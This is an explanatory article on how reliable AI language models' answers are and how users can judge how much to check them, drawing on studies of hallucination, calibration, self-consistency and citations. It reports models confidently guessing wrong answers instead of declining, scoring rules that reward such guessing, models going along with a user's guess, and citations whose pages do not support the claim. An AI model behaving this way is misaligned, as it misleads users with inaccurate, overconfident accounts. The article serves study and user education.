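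Those numbers are invented, and the distortion is probably smaller for newer models, which don't fail on all the same questions as the five on the panel. Even so, the 2–4% error rate of the top five is very likely too high for easy text questions in general.

The exam's other conditions made it harder than daily use in some ways and easier in others. The models couldn't search the web or run code, either of which would help with some questions. But every task was a single short exchange with a definite answer, and a model has more ways to go wrong when a user returns to a long conversation with a vague request.

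People also slip on questions that are "easy for people". At least three of four human raters had to answer each seed question correctly, yet Faisal gives their average accuracy on a single attempt as 90.8%, lower than the 96–98% of the best models. If slips were independent, a person with that accuracy would get 16 right answers in a row only 21% of the time. People's slips surely cluster too, so their real score would be higher, but it is still misleading to compare models with a perfectly reliable human. The models' mistakes stand out partly because they are so strange.

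Although the filter can inflate an error rate, it can't create errors on easy questions where none exist, so the exam is good evidence on an older finding. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks such as addition, anagrams and geography. The models did better on questions people expected to be easier, but the team found no range of easy questions in which users could safely stop watching for errors.

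Those models are long out of date, and the best current ones make far fewer mistakes on simple tasks, though they still make some. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues also found that early models often avoided a question, while larger and more heavily tuned ones more often gave a plausible wrong answer, which human checkers frequently missed. This shift matters most when a model lacks the facts and nothing in the question indicates that.

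### Rare facts in a familiar form

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, which were all wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

No pattern connects a person's name with a birthday, so a model can only know the dates that its training text contains. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many are missing with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. In a random sample, the share of items that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday statements in the pretraining text concern people whose birthdays appear only once, then about 20% of further birthday questions from the same source should concern people whose birthdays never appear in the text.

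For a base model, this leads to a lower limit on the error rate. In a simplified setting where each question has one arbitrary answer, the following holds with at least 99% probability:

$$\text{error rate}\;\ge\; s-\frac{2}{E}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

Here *s* is the share of one-time facts, *E* is the number of possible wrong answers, *N* is the number of training examples, and δ measures one kind of miscalibration. For birthdays, *E* is 364. With a billion examples and *s* at 20%, the second and third terms each subtract only about half a percentage point, so a well-calibrated base model would be wrong at least 19% of the time. This error rate is an average across facts, and large models seldom make mistakes about those as widely repeated as Einstein's birthday.

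An assistant doesn't have to guess, however. A program with a database and a calculator could answer the questions they cover and reply "I don't know" to everything else, without ever stating a falsehood. Kalai and colleagues therefore call such errors inevitable only for base models. They attribute the errors that persist in finished assistants to the way developers grade answers.

Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". A developer who tunes a model to score well on such benchmarks will reward confident guesses.

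Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and to subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The average score of an answer is then

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 90%, a mistake costs 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would lose a point on average by answering, so it does better to say that it doesn't know. At 95% it would gain half a point.

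Preference labels could also encourage guessing. A labeller who doesn't know the date may prefer a definite answer to an unhelpful one, and the Bradley–Terry loss would count that choice like any other. But Kalai and colleagues make their argument about benchmarks, and they note that preference tuning has reduced some falsehoods, such as common misconceptions. They also reproduce OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the model's confidence matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. Tuning can apparently make a pretrained model's confidence a less useful guide to its accuracy.

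Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied how training shapes these guesses. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on trivia and multiple-choice questions, then tested it on new questions from the same collections. The form of the questions was therefore always familiar, but the base model did not always know the content. For the trivia questions, the team measured the base model's knowledge by sampling 12 of its answers and counting the wrong ones.

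The fine-tuned model answered unfamiliar questions the way it had been trained to answer other unfamiliar questions. In one experiment, the correct option for the unfamiliar training questions was always B or C, half the time each. The model then split its answers to unfamiliar test questions between B and C, even when the right answer was A or D. In another, the team replaced the answers to unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know", and the model learned to give that answer when a test question was unfamiliar. When the team instead assigned the same number of "I don't know" answers to randomly chosen training questions, the model still gave that answer, but no more often on questions it couldn't answer than on questions it could.

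Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one cost 3, so the average reward for answering was

$$2p-3(1-p)=5p-3$$

When "I don't know" also lost 3 points, guessing was always at least as good, and the model guessed. With no penalty for "I don't know", answering had a better expected score only if *p* was above 60%, and the model increasingly declined to answer unfamiliar questions.

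Reward models had the same weakness. If every unfamiliar example in a reward model's training data was a correct answer, the model learned to rate all answers to unfamiliar questions as correct. In later experiments with biographies and plot summaries, Kang and colleagues found that overly high scores did more harm than overly low ones, which fits the pattern of over-optimisation.

These experiments used one small model, and current systems may behave differently. But the experiments separate two easily confused kinds of familiarity. A question can closely resemble the labelled prompts even when its content is new to the model. That resemblance helps the model produce an answer in the right form, whether or not it has learned the fact.

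### How often current models guess

Leading models differ widely in how often they guess. The testing company Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answered wrongly instead of declining, out of all those it failed to answer correctly. The company reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Its late October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* gave rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

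The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model didn't answer correctly, so a rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of all its answers were wrong. If a model has a hallucination rate *h* and answers a share *a* of all questions correctly, it answers a share *h*(1 − *a*) wrongly. The next table shows how many wrong answers each rate would produce if a model answered 60 of 100 questions correctly. The figure of 60 is invented, and the four models actually differ in accuracy.

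| Model | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers | Questions declined | Share of given answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 24 | 16 | 28% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 20 | 20 | 25% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 4 | 36 | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 2 | 38 | 3% |

A model with a high rate can still be the better choice if it knows more. GPT-6.2 Astra was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy on this test. A model might be right 99% of the time on well-known facts, so even a rate of 59% would produce only about six wrong answers in 1,000 questions. A high rate matters most on rare facts, and users often can't tell which facts are rare.

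The company also used different settings, running GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum reasoning effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort. But small differences in set-up can't explain a spread from 4% to 59%. The spread suggests that training, or the developers' choice of when a model should decline to answer, has a large effect on guessing. The trend towards plausible wrong answers that Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues saw in 2024 was evidently avoidable.

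Benchmarks may be starting to discourage guessing. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists AA-Omniscience, which does so, as one of nine tests in the company's main index. This is part of what Kalai and colleagues asked for, but they also wanted the established tests to change their scoring.

### Routine work and ordinary questions

Many people now give whole tasks to agents, which are models that work in several steps using software tools. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* measures how consistently agents complete such tasks, including customer-service tasks for an airline. Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only a little. Every model had a substantial gap between its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts (pass@*k*) and its chance of succeeding in all *k* (pass^*k*). Reliability improved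 moderately on highly structured tasks and hardly at all on open-ended ones.

The agents' confidence has also become better calibrated, but this hasn't consistently made it easier to tell which tasks will fail. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is well calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which tasks will fail.

A model may be unable to do work that is routine for an employee. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI, a research organisation, gave six models real tasks from its own staff, and none met its standard for an employee. The six included the top two models on Epoch's own capabilities index. The tasks required much more than a correct fact, so this result doesn't conflict with near-perfect accuracy on simple questions.

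No developer or independent tester seems to have published an error rate for 2026 models on a representative sample of ordinary questions. This rate would be hard to measure because many requests are for writing, which has no single right answer, and companies keep the largest collections of real prompts private. Researchers would need to draw questions at random from real use, limit how many came from any one person, and have people with the relevant knowledge grade several answers to each question.

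They would also need to report different kinds of questions separately. Suppose 90% of factual questions concern well-known facts, with an error rate of 0.5%, and 10% concern rare facts, with an error rate of 20%. The overall error rate would be about 2.5%, which is five times the rate for someone who asks only about well-known facts and one-eighth the rate for someone who asks only about rare ones.

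## Deciding how much to check an answer

An overall error rate is little help in judging the answer to any single question, so users have to decide case by case how much to check. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), many survey respondents wanted to know exactly how to check a result. One complained that "having to check the results seems to defeat the purpose of AI". But some answers need less checking than others, which weakens this complaint.

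### Four questions to ask

A user can estimate how much checking an answer needs by asking these questions in order:

1. Do many people ask this kind of question?
2. Are its details rare, such as a local rule or a little-known person's birthday?
3. Can the user check the answer?
4. What would an error cost?

How common the question is and how rare its details are give a rough idea of the chance of an error. The available checks and the cost of an error then determine how much effort is worthwhile. If *e* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would catch the error, *L* the cost of acting on a wrong answer and *c* the cost of the check, then checking pays on average when

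$$e\,d\,L>c$$

Suppose one person asks for a spreadsheet formula that turns dates typed as text into real dates, and another, who runs a shop in a small Colombian town, asks how many days they have to appeal a fine for their sign.

| | Spreadsheet dates | Colombian appeal deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Do many people ask this? | Yes | No, though many ask about appeals in general |
| Are the details rare? | No | Yes |
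| Can the user check the answer? | Yes, on a few rows | Yes, by reading the current law or asking a lawyer |
| What would an error cost? | Usually a few minutes | Possibly the right to appeal |

Trying the spreadsheet formula on a few rows is enough, as long as they include a date like 3 April. A formula that confuses days with months will fail visibly on 25 December, because there is no 25th month, but it will silently turn 3 April into 4 March. If the dates determine when people get paid, checking more rows makes sense, even though the question is just as routine.

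The shopkeeper should treat the model's answer as a lead to check. They can ask the model which article of which law sets the deadline, read it on an official site, and confirm that it is still in force and covers this kind of fine. The model may well be right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best model answered 90.5% of the questions correctly. But those questions came with a list of possible answers, which the shopkeeper doesn't have, and even a 10% chance of missing the deadline is high.

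Suppose a check catches 90% of errors in both cases (all figures here are invented). If the formula has a 1% chance of being wrong and an error would cost $20, checking saves 18 cents on average, which justifies a quick look. If the deadline has a 15% chance of being wrong and missing it would cost $2,000, checking saves $270 on average, which might pay for a short consultation with a lawyer.

Users are safer not acting on an answer they cannot check if an error would have serious consequences. They can skip the check where an error would hardly matter, as with a film suggestion.

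### How people extend trust from one answer to another

People often judge a model by its earlier answers instead. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured this in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 responses to pairs of questions from 79 kinds of task.

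For most random pairs, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, the change was fairly predictable from the text of the two questions. People were also more likely to change their estimate after a wrong answer (an average chance of 46%, according to a statistical model of the responses) than after a right one (32%).

Vafa and colleagues then used this statistical model to estimate how well people's expectations would match the real performance of eight language models. GPT-4 matched expectations best when right and wrong answers counted equally. When a wrong answer counted 99 times as much, as it might for a very cautious user, GPT-4 came last, although the eight scores were very close (0.379 to 0.392). It probably came last because good answers from a strong model lead people to expect too much of it on other questions. In one case, Llama 2 70B correctly tracked football players'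 positions after several swaps. People then expected it to solve an almost identical problem, which it got wrong.

Those models are now outdated, but later experiments also show trust spreading between tasks. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with a simulated AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images, and its accuracy differed by task. People whose estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Within a task, participants changed their estimates only about half as much as the evidence justified. Someone impressed by a model's grammar corrections may therefore trust its travel plans too much at first and then be slow to notice the mistakes.

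A model that is good at one task is often good at similar ones, so it is reasonable to extend some trust from one to the others. But a test that works for people can mislead when given to a model. People tend to misunderstand a concept in familiar ways, so a few well-chosen questions can show that a person understands it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often answer such questions correctly while misunderstanding the concept in ways that people don't.

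Trust also affects whether people check an answer. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), whether people checked depended mainly on how much they already trusted chatbots, and less on the answer itself. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) found that regular users trusted models' information more on every topic in its survey, but this may be because people who trust models use them more.

Some users are more selective. In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?* (2026), a study of people who work with databases, one participant had seen a model handle syntax questions well many times and now relied on it "without doubt" for such questions. This reliance is sensible if the next question is of the same kind.

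### Style and stated confidence

Fluent writing is a poor sign of accuracy because models write fluently about almost everything, and preference training can reward an answer just for looking thorough. For example, a model can state a wrong deadline with the same careful tone and tidy layout as a right one.

Polished work may also discourage checking. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. When Claude produced something like a document or code, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context. Some may have tested the result outside the conversation, where Anthropic couldn't see it.

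Asking the model how sure it is gives more information than its style does, but the quality of that information varies greatly. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. Some questions concerned rare details of well-known things, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book. The team scored the probabilities with the Brier score:

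$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Here *p* is the stated probability, and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is 90% sure adds 0.01 to the sum if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. Someone who guesses among four options and reports 25% confidence scores 0.1875 on average.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human tester's 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367, although it was one of Google's newest models in the test. Stated confidence is even less useful from small models. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether right or wrong.

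Strong models can also be badly overconfident on unusual questions. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose unsolved mathematics problems in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of solving. For the 87 problems in the main analysis, it estimated its chance of success at 62% on average, but it solved only nine (10%).

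The estimates were still useful for ranking the problems. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it had given at least a 75% chance, compared with 5 of the other 70. The model made these forecasts before starting work, which may be harder than judging a finished answer. But *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models stay overconfident partway through multi-step tasks. A user with many answers to check could start with those in which the model is least confident, but can't assume that "90% sure" means a 90% chance of being right.

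### Repeated attempts and second opinions

Another common check is to ask the same question several times in separate conversations. If a model is guessing, its answers should vary, as DeepSeek-V3's did when it gave three different birthdays for the same person. But a model can make the same mistake every time, perhaps because a misconception is common in its training text.

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers that members of a graduate computer science course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models by asking a model each question 50 times. On 77% of the hard science questions with four options, the full-sized GPT-4.1 chose the same option at least 80% of the time, and that option was wrong on 48% of those questions. When the smaller GPT-4.1 mini reasoned step by step, only 28% of its high-agreement answers were wrong. Some of the agreement came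 from a preference for options in certain positions, so changing the order of the options is a useful extra test.

Turning on a model's reasoning mode is usually worthwhile, but it makes matching answers from repeated attempts less reassuring on the problems the model still gets wrong. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. Reasoning reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half of the attempts were right, from 37% to 14% on average. But in all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on.

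Disagreement can tell a user more than agreement. Suppose that when a model's answer is right, four further attempts all match it 95% of the time, and when it is wrong, they all match it 40% of the time. With these invented figures, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the answer is right:

| Chance of a right answer beforehand | All four attempts match | At least one differs |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, as on a fairly familiar question | 90% | 25% |
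| 40%, as on an unusual question | 61% | 5% |

If the answers differ, that is a strong reason to check. Matching answers make an error less likely, but on the unusual question the chance of one is still 39%.

A different company's model may catch a mistake, but it may also repeat it. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, looked at questions on which Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer in every attempt. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, by contrast, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, worse than the best model alone.

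These results don't necessarily conflict. The 87% covers only questions that the models had already got wrong, and a short list of options makes it easier to pick the same wrong answer. Tan's figure covers all of the first model's repeated errors, including questions that the second model answered correctly. A second model can therefore expose many mistakes by disagreeing, but a vote can still pick the wrong answer.

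Asking a second model to check an answer may become less useful as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors, as do models from the same company. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

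### Asking in different words

Rewording a question can reveal unstable answers that repeating it word for word would miss. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions and their paraphrases. They turned off random sampling, so repeating a question exactly should have given the same answer each time.

GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% of one set of factual questions correctly in their original wording, and 38.4% when scored by its most common result across different wordings of each question. Although accuracy barely changed, the result changed on 14% of the questions, for example from right to wrong or from wrong to declining to answer. Across all the models and tests, up to 23% of results changed in this way. Larger models and models that reasoned first were more stable, but not fully stable.

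Specialised models have the same weakness. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about images of tissue samples. Rewording the questions had no detectable effect on accuracy but changed 8–23% of the answers. A hospital that looked only at average accuracy would not notice that some patients would get a different result because of how someone phrased the question.

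The shopkeeper could ask "How long do I have to appeal?" in one conversation and "When does this fine become final?" in another, giving the same facts each time. They shouldn't mention the deadline they expect, because models sometimes go along with a user's guess. If the two answers imply different deadlines, at least one is wrong, but the shopkeeper still needs to read the law even if the answers agree.

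### Sources that open

A link lets a user check an answer against something the model didn't write, but only if the user reads the page. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports with links to their sources. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page. But the page supported the claim only 39% to 77% of the time, depending on the model.

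Allowing models to search more made their citations less reliable. As the limit on GPT-5.4's searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of its claims that were supported by the cited sources fell from 79% to 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%. The links remained just as likely to work and to be relevant, so a long list of working, relevant links doesn't guarantee that the sources support the claims.

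The method may understate how often the claims were true, because the language model that judged support counted correct claims as unsupported if the page didn't mention them. The team also applied a link at the end of a passage to all the preceding sentences that had no link. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark that found a different level of support, 78–94%, but adds that models invent 3–13% of the web addresses they cite.

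A user can check a claim by finding the passage with the relevant number or rule and reading enough around it to see when and where it applies. Asking the model to explain why its source supports the answer is a weaker check. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people accepted a model's answers more often when the model also wrote an explanation. For lists and summaries, people who had the explanation judged the answers slightly less accurately than people who had the source document.

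### Testing a model on one's own questions

An organisation that uses a model regularly can measure the model's error rate directly. It should draw questions at random from real use, have someone with the relevant knowledge establish the right answers, and run the model with the settings and tools that staff will use. Whoever writes the answer key shouldn't see the model's answers first, because a plausible mistake could influence them.

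Even a perfect score leaves some uncertainty. If a model has an error rate *e*, its chance of getting *n* independent questions right is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-e)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad e=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

For 60 questions without a failure, the bound is 4.9%. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of questions.

| Result | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
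|---|---|
| No failures in 20 questions | 13.9% |
| No failures in 60 questions | 4.9% |
| One failure in 60 questions | 7.7% |
| No failures in 300 questions | 1.0% |

Small samples also give wide ranges for the true success rate when some attempts fail. Khaitan's team calculated that solving nine of 87 problems is consistent with a true success rate from 5.5% to 18.5%.

The calculation requires independent questions. Asking ten questions in six wordings each is a good way to test whether the answers stay consistent, but it doesn't count as 60 trials, because a model that lacks a fact will probably fail on most of the wordings. If staff change their instructions to the model after seeing its mistakes, they need new questions for the next test. They should also retest when the developer updates the model or when users start asking for different things.

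### What an average hides

A good overall result can conceal a high error rate on unusual questions. In this invented example, 95% of an organisation's questions are routine, with an error rate of 2%, and 5% are unusual, with an error rate of 20%:

| Kind of question | Number | Error rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 950 | 2% | 19 |
| Unusual | 50 | 20% | 10 |
| All | 1,000 | 2.9% | 29 |

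Unusual questions make up a twentieth of the total but cause about a third of the errors. A random test of 60 questions would include only about three of them, and the model would have a 17% chance of answering all 60 correctly. If it did, the organisation could correctly conclude that the overall error rate is probably below 5%, even though the model answers one in five unusual questions incorrectly.

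To get the same 5% bound for unusual questions, the organisation would need to test 60 of them. A random sample would need about 1,200 questions to include that many, so sampling each kind separately requires far less testing.

By the same figures, checking is most useful for unusual answers. If checks catch every error, checking all 50 unusual answers finds ten errors, or one for every five checks, while checking routine answers finds one for every 50. With time for 100 checks, staff who check every unusual answer and 50 routine ones would find about 11 errors, compared with about three if they chose 100 answers at random. Routine answers should also get priority if a mistake in them would have serious consequences.

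Staff can sort new questions by how common the questions and their details are. They will sometimes misjudge this, so they should keep checking a random sample of the answers they class as routine.
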